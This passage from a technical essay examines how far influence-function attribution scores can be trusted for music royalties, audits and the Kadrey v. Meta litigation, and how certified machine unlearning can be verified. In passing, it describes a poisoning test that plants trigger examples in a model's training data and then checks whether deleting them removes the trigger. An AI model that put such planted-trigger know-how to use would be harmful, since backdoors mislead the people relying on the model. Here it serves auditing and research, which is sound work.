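Developers may defend a disputed score by citing their method's linear datamodeling score (LDS), for which 0.5 is a good result. The LDS is the correlation between predicted and actual outputs over random training subsets of equal size. Even if retraining had no noise and each training example made a fixed contribution to the output, this would equal the correlation between the scores of single examples and their true contributions. At 0.5, the scores would explain only a quarter of the variance in those contributions.

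If the scores and the true contributions both follow a bell curve, the scores put two randomly chosen examples in the wrong order about a third of the time. Extreme scores are more reliable. An example that scores three standard deviations above the mean has an above-average true contribution about 96% of the time, compared with 61% for an example half a standard deviation above. Whether an LDS of 0.5 helps a claimant therefore depends on how unusual the disputed score is. Seed noise lowers the measured LDS, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.5.

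The LDS hardly depends on any one example's score. With 5,000 training examples, reversing the sign of a typical score changes the correlation by about 0.0004. The published figure is also an average over queries, so a figure of 0.5 could come from an LDS of 0.9 on half the queries and 0.1 on the other half.

LDS also cannot confirm payment shares or the signs of the scores. All the subsets have the same size, so adding a constant to every score changes every predicted sum by the same amount and does not affect their ranks. In the earlier example with contributions of 3, 1, −1 and −2, adding 2 to each gives 5, 3, 1 and 0. The LDS is still 0.8, but the two harmful examples no longer have negative scores. If payment is split in proportion to positive scores, the first example's share falls from 75% to 56%.

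Evidence from sources that resemble the disputed one in size, type and score would be more relevant. If retraining confirmed 90 of 100 attribution claims about such sources, a court or an auditor would have some idea how much weight to give the next one.

### Claimants who own many examples

Most claimants own more than one training example. A publisher may have thousands of books, each filling many training sequences. A group's score is usually the sum of its examples' individual scores, which ignores that removing the group also removes its contribution to the curvature.

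Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, show that this makes influence functions underestimate the effect of removals, especially when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of training examples or exceeds it. Their remedy multiplies the influence of each example by

1/(1 − h)

where h is the example's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature that the example itself supplies in the directions where it acts. For a logistic regression that gives the example probability p of belonging to the positive class,

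h = p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x / N

where x is the vector of inputs. The correction accounts for the loss of each example's own curvature, but the corrected influences still simply add up.

In the one-parameter model with training values 1, 2, 3 and 6, every example has a leverage of ¼, so the factor is 4/3.

| Removed | Sum of influence estimates | Sum of rescaled estimates | True move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.75 | −1 | −1 |
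| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.75 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |

Rescaling gives the exact effect of removing a single source but only partly corrects the estimate for a pair. Removing the 3 alone has no effect, but removing it together with the 6 moves the minimum 1.5 times as far as removing the 6 alone. A claim that one source had no effect can therefore be true but misleading about a group that includes it.

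To test the method, Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regressions on five classification tasks: environmental sounds, cats and dogs, trucks and automobiles, dogs and fish, and spam email. The models had 512 to 3,294 inputs and 1,600 to 9,600 training examples. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the data, choosing some groups at random and others because their members were similar or had high influence, and refitted the model each time. In nearly every case the rescaled estimates were close to the true changes, while ordinary influence functions typically underestimated them.

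Underestimation matters more for accountability when it affects groups unequally. On the cats-and-dogs task, the ordinary estimates ranked the groups incorrectly because the relationship between estimate and truth depended on how the experimenters had chosen the group. Without a penalty on the weights, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. Average leverage on that task is therefore at most 2,048/9,600 = 0.21, which gives a correction factor of 1.27, but individual examples can be far from the average. If two works have the same influence score but leverages of 0.5 and 0.1, rescaling for leverage raises the first work's share of a joint payment from 50% to 64%. Examples unlike the rest of the data usually have high leverage, so payments based on ordinary scores would tend to undercompensate the most distinctive works.

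Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction only on logistic regression, and it still requires an inverse Hessian. Their informal analysis of a simple linear model suggests that it works for groups much smaller than N/√d, where d is the number of parameters. For the cats and dogs, N/√d is about 212 examples, or 2.2% of the data. Damping would also reduce the computed leverage, so a heavily damped score would receive almost no correction.

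### Redundant and opposing examples

Rescaling treats each example separately, so it cannot detect that two examples are near-duplicates. Heo and colleagues add a term for each pair. Writing uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ for the shift due to example i, and H_f for the Hessian of the query measurement f, they estimate the change when a group is removed as

(1/N) Σᵢ qᵀuᵢ + (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀH_f uⱼ

The first sum is the usual group score. The second sum grows when the examples shift the model in similar directions. If f is a loss that curves upward, the second sum is positive, so the usual score underestimates the harm from removing a helpful group and overestimates the benefit from removing a harmful one.

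Both estimates were compared with retraining from scratch on six combinations of dataset and model, using groups of similar examples and models ranging from logistic regression to a ResNet-9. The estimate with the pairwise term had the highest rank correlation in every case, exceeding the ordinary sum's by up to 0.67. The ordinary sum's correlation was near zero on the harder combinations. The groups were chosen to be difficult, so the gain might be smaller for a claimant with a varied catalogue.

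The pairwise term is also more sensitive to regularization than the ordinary term, because it contains the inverse Hessian twice. Along a direction with curvature 0.001, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.02 divides the ordinary term by about 10 and the pairwise term by about 110. Heo and colleagues nevertheless report that their results are robust to the choice of λ.

Another of their experiments shows that individual scores can be a poor guide to how useful a set of examples is. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on 13,534 examples, 5% of a pool of instructions, chosen in different ways. Averaged over seven tasks, the model scored 63.0 with random examples, 57.3 with the examples that had the highest individual influence, and 66.9 when the selection accounted for interactions between examples. On grade-school mathematics, the scores were 46.8, 19.4 and 52.7. A scheme that paid for individual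 influence would have paid the most for a set less useful than a random one.

Redundancy also creates a fairness problem that better estimates can't solve. If two publishers supply copies of the same text, removing either copy may change almost nothing, while removing both changes a great deal. The Shapley value from game theory, which averages a contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could have joined, would give each publisher half the credit for the text. A contract could also reasonably pay only the original publisher.

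A group score near zero may also hide large effects that cancel out. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, split each group into two clusters and adjust each cluster's weight to account for the curvature that the removed examples contributed. For 100 random groups and 100 queries, this raised the median R², which measures how closely the predicted effect sizes match the actual ones, from 0.891 to 0.945 on a logistic regression and from 0.965 to 0.975 on a ResNet-9. In all three models tested, the ordinary score had larger errors for groups whose members' scores varied more.

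Those results use the PBRF as the reference, so they don't show that the scores predict the effects of retraining. They do support the precaution of reporting both the total score for a claimant's catalogue and the spread of scores within it. Choi and colleagues warn that influence estimates "should not be treated as definitive evidence about individual examples".

### Checking scores that someone else computed

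The developer usually has the data, the model and the computing power, and may also be the party that has to pay. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) presents a protocol that lets a weaker party (the verifier) check the scores of the developer (the prover).

Simply testing how well the scores predict retraining is not enough. Suppose the mean squared error is 0.22. The verifier can't tell whether that is the best possible result or whether honest scores would have achieved 0.022. A prover who pays in proportion to the scores could halve all of them and blame the larger error on the difficulty of the task. The verifier therefore also needs to know the lowest error that any additive scores could achieve. The protocol works as follows:

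1. The verifier sends the prover a list of random subsets of the training data, with a seed for each.
2. The prover trains a model on each subset and returns the models together with the attribution scores.
3. The verifier retrains a secretly chosen sample of these models and stops if any of them differ from the prover's.
4. The verifier uses the prover's models to estimate the lowest possible error, and trains some further models to measure the error of the submitted scores.
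5. The verifier accepts the scores if the two errors differ by less than a tolerance ε.

The estimate of the lowest error comes from pairs of overlapping subsets. Let ρ measure the overlap, from 0 for unrelated subsets to 1 for identical ones. The average product of the two models' outputs is

B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

where B₁ is the variance due to additive effects and the later terms come from interactions. Fitting this curve at a few small values of ρ gives B₀ and B₁. Subtracting both from the average squared output leaves the part that no additive scores can explain.

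The number of training runs the verifier needs grows as 1/ε² and doesn't depend on dataset size. Without the prover's help, it would grow as 1/ε³. The check also doesn't depend on how the prover computed the scores, so it can expose bias from damping or truncation without anyone having to argue about λ. An honest prover who used influence functions may therefore fail the check, as Karchmer and colleagues acknowledge.

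The verifier learns about the average error over random subsets, not about any single score. Suppose the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and each subset includes every example with probability one half. The gap between the submitted scores' error and the best scores' error is then the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of scores. With 50,000 examples, the best scores have a typical size of at most 0.0045. With a tolerance of 0.01, the prover could misstate one score by 0.1, about 22 times that size, or add 0.0045 to each of a favoured contributor's 500 scores. The prover could also halve every score and still pass if the additive variance B₁ were below 0.04.

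A stricter tolerance would prevent this, but it would also remove the protocol's advantage. Limiting the error in any one score to 0.0045 would require an ε of about 0.00002, and the protocol would then need 1/ε², or about 2.5 billion, training runs. The protocol is therefore better suited to catching a prover who distorts the scores as a whole than to settling a dispute about one book.

The check also requires both parties to agree on the training set, architecture and training procedure, and it doesn't establish that the deployed model came from them. A claimant without access to the full training set couldn't take part. Even a few hundred training runs would be far too expensive for a large pretrained model.

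Even an honest calculation of attribution scores can start from data that an interested party has manipulated. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that a participant can inflate its measured contribution without reducing the model's accuracy.

### Payment for music

Music licensing has gone furthest in tying payments to attribution. In September 2025 the Swedish rights society STIM licensed its members' works to Songfox, a start-up whose users generate songs with AI. According to Euronews' *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company* (2025), Songfox must use technology from another company, Sureel, to trace each output to the works behind it. STIM said the arrangement "makes revenues auditable in real time".

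STIM's own explanation of the licence is more cautious. STIM divides the money for training equally among all the licensed works and uses attribution only for the money from generated music. It calls attribution "relatively new and untested", and where the results aren't reliable, it pays according to how the service used the works in training. Licensees initially submit their analyses monthly so that STIM can evaluate the technology. The fallback is sensible for scores that change too much with the settings, but STIM gives no numerical threshold for reliability.

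In July 2026 the Canadian society SOCAN, which has more than 200,000 members, approved the start-up Musical AI as an attribution provider. ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) describes reports that can be used in royalty calculations whenever a work leaves a "measurable imprint" on an output. Hypebot's headline, *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026), suggests that payment will start later than tracking. There appears to be no published definition of a measurable imprint and no published error rate for the method.

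These companies don't necessarily use influence functions. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* distinguishes firms that promise to track influence within the model, including Musical AI and Sureel, from others that split the money according to each contributor's share of the dataset. A proportional split avoids the inverse Hessian, but it ignores which works affected the output. *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes basing royalties on training-data attribution, which it uses as a substitute for retraining, and reports that the substitute is faithful on public and proprietary music datasets.

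Royalty payments may not require much accuracy for each song. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that attribution "need only be fit-for-purpose", since existing royalty systems already rely on samples, proxies and negotiated rules. This is persuasive for random errors, which largely cancel over thousands of outputs, but regularization bias doesn't cancel in the same way. If damping suppresses the directions through which a composer's works influence the model, that composer can be underpaid month after month. Venable itself leaves open whether attribution can become reliable enough for the market to trust.

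### Audits and litigation

For audits, Nautival offers *Traceprop* as a source of records under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, which requires organizations that deploy high-risk AI systems to keep automatically generated logs. The software stores a compressed gradient for each training example, along with the file it came from. This log can document which data went into training even if the attribution scores are poor. The scores had an LDS of 0.64 on a small transformer, but on the language model Pythia-160M, the results of *Traceprop* and its competitors were indistinguishable from noise. Keeping a log therefore doesn't show that its attribution scores are accurate, and the logging requirement doesn't set a standard for their accuracy.

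The claim that a source had no effect has already appeared in litigation. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) summarizes a case in which authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from online "shadow libraries". An expert witness for Meta put the effect of a single book on standard benchmarks at less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise", according to Vanity Fair, as quoted in a post on the blog nickmvincent.

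A benchmark result is weak evidence for such a strong claim. Benchmarks measure general ability, and a book could leave the scores unchanged while strongly affecting what the model writes about the book's characters. A large collection could also have a large effect even if each book's effect is small. If each of 10,000 books contributed 0.0006%, a hundredth of the expert's limit, and their effects added up, the collection would contribute 6%.

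However, according to the Daily Journal, the court reasoned that a whole book does more to train a language model than half of it would, and therefore found it reasonably necessary for Meta to copy entire books. This is compatible with the expert's figure only if "no different from noise" means too small to measure rather than zero. A defendant who argues that training required complete copies will find it awkward to also argue that each copy contributed nothing.

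Neither point decided the case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Meta partial summary judgment in its *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*. According to the Authors Guild, the thirteen plaintiffs had not provided enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. The ruling binds only those authors. No court or regulator appears to have stated how accurate an attribution score must be to count as evidence.

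## Using influence estimates to claim that data have been unlearned

Erasing someone's files doesn't change a model that has already trained on them. Machine unlearning tries to remove the data's effect from the model without retraining it from scratch. A developer can do this by updating the model with an influence estimate of the parameter shift, (1/N)H⁻¹g, and this method can come with a mathematical guarantee, at least for convex models. A developer who has used any unlearning method can also cite a low influence score as proof that none of the data's effect remains. The score is much weaker evidence than a guarantee, because regularization can leave some effects in the model and also hide them from the score.

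Attribution can also guide unlearning without certifying that the data have been unlearned. *GUARD* (Niu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes the dot product between the gradient of each example to be forgotten and the average gradient of the data to be kept. It unlearns an example more gently when the two gradients align, to protect the model's other knowledge. On a language-model benchmark, this raised a text-overlap score on the retained data from 0.18 to 22.40 when the underlying method was gradient ascent. Computing the dot product does not require the Hessian, but its proven closeness to an influence score depends on the spread of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which is wide in deep networks.

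### Exact unlearning and certified removal

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines exact unlearning as requiring the updated model to have the same distribution across random seeds as one retrained without the deleted data. Retraining from scratch achieves this. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called SISA that requires less computation. SISA trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions, so a deletion requires retraining only one of them.

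Certified removal allows a small difference between the two distributions. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require that for every set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(updated model is in T) / P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε

When ε = 0.1, no outcome is more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other, so even an expert with full access to the weights learns little about which procedure produced them. When ε = 5, an outcome can be up to about 148 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. A weaker version of the guarantee also lets the probabilities differ by a small extra amount δ.

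The definition comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the result of training. A differentially private model needs no update after a deletion, but it is usually less accurate.

Certified removal requires more than weights similar to those of a model retrained without the removed data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear regression in which each training input activates a different weight. With weight decay, a weight ends up at exactly zero if its example was absent from training. If a removal update leaves that weight small but nonzero, anyone who inspects it can tell that the example was in the training data.

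### A certificate for convex models

Guo and colleagues certify removal for linear models with a convex loss and weight decay ω. The procedure has three parts:

1. Before training, draw a random vector b and add bᵀθ to the summed loss.
2. When a deletion request arrives, take one Newton step towards the minimum of the loss on the remaining data.
3. Check that the step's error is small enough for the randomness in b to hide it.

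The Newton step differs from an influence estimate only in using the Hessian of the remaining examples. In the one-parameter model with values 1, 2, 3 and 6, removing the 6 leaves a summed curvature of 3, so the Newton step is −3/3 = −1. This is the exact change in the parameter, whereas the influence estimate is −0.75.

A Newton step is exact for any quadratic loss. For other losses, it ends near the new minimum, at a point where the gradient of the remaining loss is some vector u instead of zero. Guo and colleagues prove that the length of u is at most

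r = 4γC²/(ω²(N − 1))

where C limits the gradient of a single example's loss and γ limits how fast the loss's second derivative changes. For logistic regression with inputs no longer than 1, this simplifies to 1/(ω²(N − 1)).

The random term b hides u. The updated weights exactly minimize a loss with b − u in place of b, so retraining would have produced the same weights if the random draw had been b − u. When the noise is broad compared with u, b and b − u are almost equally likely, and an observer can't tell which was drawn. Gaussian noise with standard deviation cr/ε gives a certificate with δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2), so δ = 0.0001 requires c ≈ 4.4.

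The table applies these formulas to a logistic regression on 60,000 examples with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. The last column shows how far the noise typically moves the weights along a direction where weight decay supplies all the curvature.

| Weight decay ω | Error bound r | Noise in the loss | Typical shift in the flattest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.0012 |
| 0.001 | 17 | 73 | 1.2 |
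| 0.0001 | 1,700 | 7,300 | 1,200 |

Each tenfold cut in weight decay makes this shift a thousand times larger. Directions in which the Hessian has almost no curvature therefore make certification harder, just as they make influence scores unstable. Guo and colleagues also derive a bound from the actual training data and Newton step, which is much tighter in practice.

Errors accumulate over successive deletions, so if each adds an error of at most r, the bound after T deletions is Tr. Since the noise is fixed at training time, a developer can certify only a limited number of deletions before retraining. If the noise is enough to mask a total error of 1 and each deletion adds at most 0.01, the developer can certify a hundred deletions. The method also can't certify deletions from a model trained without the random term.

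### How much noise the error requires

The noise must cover the largest error that the developer can't rule out, even if the actual error is far smaller. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, show how large this difference can be. They study logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, d parameters and k randomly chosen deletions, where k and d are both far below √N. Apart from constants and logarithms, they find:

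- average error of the Newton step: kd/N²
- average distance between the Newton step and the influence estimate: (k^(3/2)d^(1/2) + k^(1/2)d^(3/2))/N²

Dividing the second expression by the first gives √(k/d) + √(d/k). With 100 parameters and one deletion, this is about 10, so a certificate based on the influence estimate would need roughly ten times as much noise. A certificate also has to cover the worst choice of deletions, not just a random one. The worst-case formulas again give a factor of about 10 in the same case, but the advantage disappears once k is much larger than d.

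Earlier error bounds grow as 1/ω³, where ω is the weight decay. The weight decay that typically gives the best predictions is about d/N for d parameters and N examples, and at that value the bounds for k deletions grow as k²N/d². The typical error scales as kd/N². For a million examples, 100 parameters and ten deletions, the first expression is 10,000 and the second is a billionth. Noise matched to the older bounds would be about ten trillion times larger than the typical error requires.

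Rubinstein and Hopkins get a better bound by looking only at the loss near the point where the Newton step ends. If the gradient at that point has length at most G₀, and the curvature around it is at least σ₀ in every direction, then a minimum lies within G₀/σ₀ of the point, as long as this distance stays inside the region they checked. The bound is still weak when the curvature is low. With σ₀ = 0.001 and a remaining gradient of length 0.001, the minimum could be one unit away.

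These results could make certificates for convex models far more practical, but a developer can't simply insert kd/N² into the noise formula. That rate holds with high probability for normally distributed inputs, but a certificate needs conditions that hold for the data in question. For a network, the theorem shows only that some local minimum lies near the Newton step, and retraining might end at a different one.

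### What breaks without convexity

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the certificate to losses that aren't convex. They replace the Newton step with a damped one that uses (H + λI)⁻¹, and add Gaussian noise to the resulting weights. If D bounds the distance between the updated and the retrained weights, their formula for the noise's standard deviation is

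(D/ε)√(2 ln(1.25/δ))

To obtain D, they keep the length of the weight vector below a limit C throughout training. They assume that the original and the retrained model each minimize their training loss within this limit, and that the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance. The bound, with σ_min as the smallest eigenvalue of H, is

D = 2C(MC + λ)/(λ + σ_min)

The theorem requires λ to exceed the largest absolute eigenvalue of H, but the proof only requires λ to exceed the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue.

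The bound is the sum of two terms. The first, 2C × MC/(λ + σ_min), covers the change in curvature between the two models and shrinks towards zero as λ grows. The second, 2C × λ/(λ + σ_min), covers the correction that damping suppresses. It approaches 2C as λ grows and never falls below 2C if H has a zero or negative eigenvalue.

Because of that floor, the theorem never proves that the Newton step brings the model any closer to the retrained one when the Hessian is indefinite. Two weight vectors of length at most C can't be more than 2C apart, so the original model already satisfies a bound of 2C. A developer could skip the step, add noise calibrated to a distance of 2C, and get a better certificate.

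The experiments show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,000 images from a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with C = 20, and compared the bound with the actual distance to a retrained model.

| λ | Published bound | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.51 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.18 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.17 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.17 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.17 |

Increasing the damping λ lowers the bound towards 2C = 40 but barely changes the actual distance from the retrained model. At λ = 10,000 the update is close to zero, so the original model was probably also about 26.17 from the retrained one.

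Zhang and colleagues later corrected the part of their bound that covers error from the iterative solver. With their published settings, the corrected part alone exceeds 640 at every λ, so the numbers in the table are too small to follow from the corrected theorem.

### Which constants a developer can measure

A developer chooses λ and can enforce C. The Lanczos method can estimate σ_min but doesn't prove a limit on it. M is much harder to establish, because it has to hold throughout the region the proof covers. So is L, the corresponding limit on how fast the gradient changes, which appears in the solver term. In a network with ReLU activations, neither constant is finite, because gradients jump when a unit switches on.

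Zhang and colleagues set M and L to 1 and σ_min to 0. For the small MNIST network, they used random minibatches to estimate the largest absolute eigenvalue of H at about 12.1, but they set λ to 1. They argue that the certificate holds for any choice of M, L and σ_min, though its calculated level may be imprecise. But if ε is unknown, no one can tell from the certificate how much protection it gives.

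Even the reported levels are very weak, with ε between 100 and 5,000 and δ between 0.1 and 1. An ε of 100 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10⁴³, and a δ of 1 allows any difference. For the MNIST network, the published settings and formulas imply an ε of about 49,000 at δ = 0.1, before adding solver error.

The method might still work better than its certificate suggests, so Zhang and colleagues also tested it. On CIFAR-10, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) on the deleted images was 88.0 for the original model, 87.8 after certified unlearning and 82.7 after retraining, so by this measure the update removed almost nothing. On MNIST and a set of house-number photographs, the update moved the score more than halfway towards that of the retrained model, but the original and retrained models differed by only about one point, similar to the variation between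 random seeds. The update was more than ten times faster than retraining.

### Deletion requests that resemble one another

People who ask for deletion are rarely a random sample, since they may live in one jurisdiction or object to one sensitive category of data. In *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, Guo and Cao (2026) argue that deleting such non-random data moves the minimum too far for one Newton step, and that the error bound therefore requires excessive noise.

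Their method takes several shorter steps. Each step minimizes a damped quadratic model within a trust region, a ball around the current weights where they trust the approximation. They accept the step only if the actual fall in loss agrees well enough with the prediction, and otherwise shrink the region. They also limit the radius to at most the gradient's length divided by the local estimate of L.

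To bound the distance from the retrained model, Guo and Cao assume that the damped loss curves upward by at least μ in every direction throughout the region that the steps explore. After J steps, the bound is

√(2/μ) × (1 − aμ/L)^(J/2) × √(initial loss − retrained loss)

where a, between 0 and 1, depends on the acceptance rule and the solver's accuracy. Unlike the bound for a single damped step, this one can shrink towards zero with further steps. But μ is an assumption, not a measurement. The loss in the bound also includes a penalty ½λ‖θ‖², so the guarantee concerns retraining with that penalty. If the original training used less weight decay, the target is a different model.

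In tests with biased deletions, the updated model's F1 score on CIFAR-10 test images was 3.15 points below the retrained model's, compared with a gap of 9.28 points for Zhang and colleagues' method. On MNIST, the gaps were 1.37 and 4.18 points. The retrained models differed between methods, which may explain part of the improvement. The gaps mainly measure how much accuracy the updated model keeps, so they are stronger evidence of a better model than of a more complete deletion.

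### The part of the data that damping leaves behind

With λ = 0.02, a damped step makes 99.8% of the full correction along a direction with curvature 10. Along a direction with curvature 0.001, it makes only about 5%, so about 95% of the data's influence along that direction stays in the model.

Because the training loss hardly changes along a flat direction, a developer who checks accuracy on the remaining data won't find the remainder. It can still do harm, and the linear regression of Guo and colleagues shows how an attacker could find it. Suppose the deleted example had pushed a weight that only it affected to 3, and weight decay of 0.001 supplies the only remaining curvature. Retraining would set the weight to zero, while a Newton step with λ = 0.02 leaves it at 2.86. Anyone who queries the model with the deleted input can still recover most of what the model learned from it.

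Noise can hide the remainder, but only if it is large. For ε close to 1 and δ = 0.0001, the formula Zhang and colleagues use gives the noise a standard deviation of about 12 for every weight, four times the size of the weight that needed deleting.

A stronger defence relies on the randomness of training. Retrained networks may vary widely along flat directions from one seed to the next, and a remainder much smaller than this variation is hard to detect in any one direction. But an attacker can detect it easily by combining enough directions. If the remainder equals a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 10,000 independent directions, the combined signal is ten standard deviations. A developer who calls the remainder harmless therefore has to compare it with the variation among retrained models across all these directions together.

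### Letting the deletion determine the damping

Reducing λ removes more of the data, but it can also ruin the model. Bui and colleagues, whose pseudo-inverse update reduced a classifier to guessing, derive the length of the update under both standard remedies. For the pseudo-inverse, it is

√(Σₖ (vₖᵀg)²/σₖ²)

where g is the gradient on the remaining data and the sum leaves out only eigenvalues of exactly zero. Damping limits the terms from tiny eigenvalues but brings the zero eigenvalues back, each with a contribution of (vₖᵀg)²/λ², so a very small λ can make the update just as oversized.

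Their alternative, CureNewton, adds a cubic penalty (L₃/3)‖Δθ‖³ to the quadratic model of the remaining loss, where Δθ is the update and the Hessian changes by at most 2L₃ per unit of distance. Under that assumption, the penalized model never underestimates the true loss. Setting its gradient to zero gives a damped Newton step with

λ = L₃‖Δθ‖

The damping and the length of the step depend on each other, so the algorithm searches for a damping value that is consistent with the step it produces. The search starts just above the value needed to cancel the most negative eigenvalue. Requests that require a larger change automatically get more damping.

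The next table shows this for one parameter, with L₃ = 1 and a gradient of 0.01.

| Curvature | Undamped step | Cubic step | Resulting λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0995 | 0.0995 |
| 0 | undefined | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.01 | towards a maximum | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Cubic regularization keeps the step finite in every row, but along the direction with curvature 0.001 it makes only 1% of the undamped correction. It therefore prevents an oversized update but can leave some of the data's influence in the model.

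Bui and colleagues report that CureNewton performs about as well as the leading unlearning methods across several models and datasets, whether data are deleted in one batch or in successive batches. Users don't have to tune λ by hand, but the method still needs a value for L₃. Because they aim for weights close to those of a retrained model rather than a matching distribution of weights, their method doesn't by itself provide certified removal.

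### Why a low score isn't proof

Successfully deleting an example can raise its influence score on the updated model, because the model may then fit the example worse. In the one-parameter model, the slope of the 6's loss is −3 before deletion. After retraining without the 6, the parameter is 2 and the slope is −4, so adding the 6 back would have a larger effect. A low score after deletion doesn't confirm that the deletion worked, since it can also mean that the model still fits the example well.

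A better check estimates how much further the model would have to move to reach the minimum for the remaining data. This estimate is zero after a perfect deletion. But it also needs an inverse Hessian, and if it uses the same regularization as the deletion, it misses the same things the deletion did. The table shows this for example B from the toy Hessian. The full effect of B on the query is 3.3, omitting the common factor of 1/N.

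| Method for both deletion and check | Effect removed | Effect remaining | Remaining effect according to the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | 3.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Damping, λ = 0.001 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Damping, λ = 0.02 | 0.41 | 2.89 | 0.16 |
| Damping, λ = 1 | 0.11 | 3.19 | 0.03 |
| Truncation at 0.05 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0 |

Raising λ from 0.001 to 1 improves the reported result even though it makes the deletion worse. With truncation, the reported result is complete success, although 91% of the effect remains. A developer could therefore pass this check by choosing stronger regularization, even without intending to deceive.

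Checking with a smaller λ than the deletion used would reveal more of the data's remaining influence, but also more noise. A high result is therefore a reason to investigate, but a low result gives no evidence about influence in directions that the method suppresses.

### Testing the model instead

A membership test measures how accurately an attacker can guess whether particular examples were in the training data. Its results need a retrained model for comparison. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the attack was 79.8% accurate on the retrained model and 78.0% accurate on the model with certified unlearning. The 78.0% does not show that the deletion failed, because accuracy was similar on the retrained model. Nor does the lower figure show that unlearning worked better than retraining, because the attack was trained on retrained models and was therefore better suited to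 them.

Guo and Cao instead compare deleted examples with examples that were never used in training. If the attack can't distinguish the two groups, it scores about 50%. On CIFAR-10 it scored 54.4% on their updated model and 55.8% on the retrained one. The retrained model doesn't score exactly 50% because biased deletions differ from ordinary unseen data, so even this test requires comparison with a retrained model.

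Average accuracy also hides failures that affect only a few people. Suppose that, in a test on 1,000 deleted and 1,000 unseen examples, the attack identifies ten deleted examples with certainty and guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy is 50.25%, so the unlearning appears to have worked, even though ten people have no protection from the attack. And a weak result shows only that this particular attack failed.

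In a poisoning test, the tester plants examples that teach the model a distinctive response to a trigger, requests their deletion, and checks whether the trigger still works. The tester knows exactly what the model should forget and can easily see when it hasn't. But the tester has to plant the examples before training. A trigger strong enough to measure may also affect the model along directions of higher curvature than an ordinary record would, so a method could remove the trigger's effect but leave much of the influence of such a record.

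A recovery test looks for knowledge that a small change to the weights can bring back. In *SoK*, a survey of 187 works on unlearning and on making data hard to learn, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on CIFAR-10 models. They replaced one class of images with versions altered to resist learning, then unlearned that class and tried to recover accuracy on the clean images. Models unlearned by influence functions or gradient ascent differed clearly from retrained ones in this test, while fine-tuned models didn't. The altered images make this an unusual case, but the result shows that a model's current behaviour can be a poor guide to how much it has forgotten.

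Retraining provides the most direct comparison, but it requires the computation that unlearning was meant to avoid. One retrained model isn't enough, because certified removal compares distributions. A tester would need more than 2,000 models of each kind to detect that some outcome has a probability of 2% after unlearning and 1% after retraining. That difference corresponds to an ε of at least 0.69, so retraining can expose a badly failed deletion but can't realistically confirm a strong certificate. It is most useful as a spot check on small models, for the kinds of data that people ask to delete.

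### Auditing the procedure

Thudi and colleagues argue that inspecting a model's weights can't prove that data were deleted, because different datasets can produce the same weights. In the one-parameter model, for example, training on 1, 2, 3 and 6 gives a parameter of 3, and so does training on the 3 alone. Someone who finds a parameter of 3 can't tell whether the 6 was used in training.

The same problem affects training logs. A developer might offer a log of the batches and weights at each step, so that an auditor can recompute the steps. But a gradient step depends only on the batch's average gradient. In the one-parameter model, a batch of 1, 2 and 6 has the same average gradient as the single example 3. The developer could replace one with the other in the log, and every recomputed step would still match. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and show that it is possible for standard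 models and datasets, within the small error an auditor has to accept because different computers give slightly different results.

They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms. The deletion procedure must have the right properties, and the developer must provide evidence of running it correctly. They suggest verifiable computation, which lets an outsider check that a program ran as claimed. An auditor could also make forging harder by fixing the random order of the data before training, so the developer couldn't choose convenient batches afterwards.

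Thudi and colleagues claim that their argument invalidates existing approximate methods, since those can be justified only by their process. This is persuasive against methods whose success is measured by closeness to one retrained model, but less damaging to certified removal, whose guarantee already describes a procedure and must hold for every dataset it covers. A valid certificate proves that the algorithm removes data, and an audit can then show that the developer used it.

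*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* agrees that definitions based on retraining are "generally not auditable" but proposes a different remedy, which replaces comparison with an unknown retrained model with a test of statistical independence on the model's outputs. If independence holds and the model stays useful enough, the paper's theorem gives an approximate version of the usual guarantee. An auditor could then test outputs directly, although the theorem's assumptions and the available samples would still limit the result.

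### What erasure law asks for

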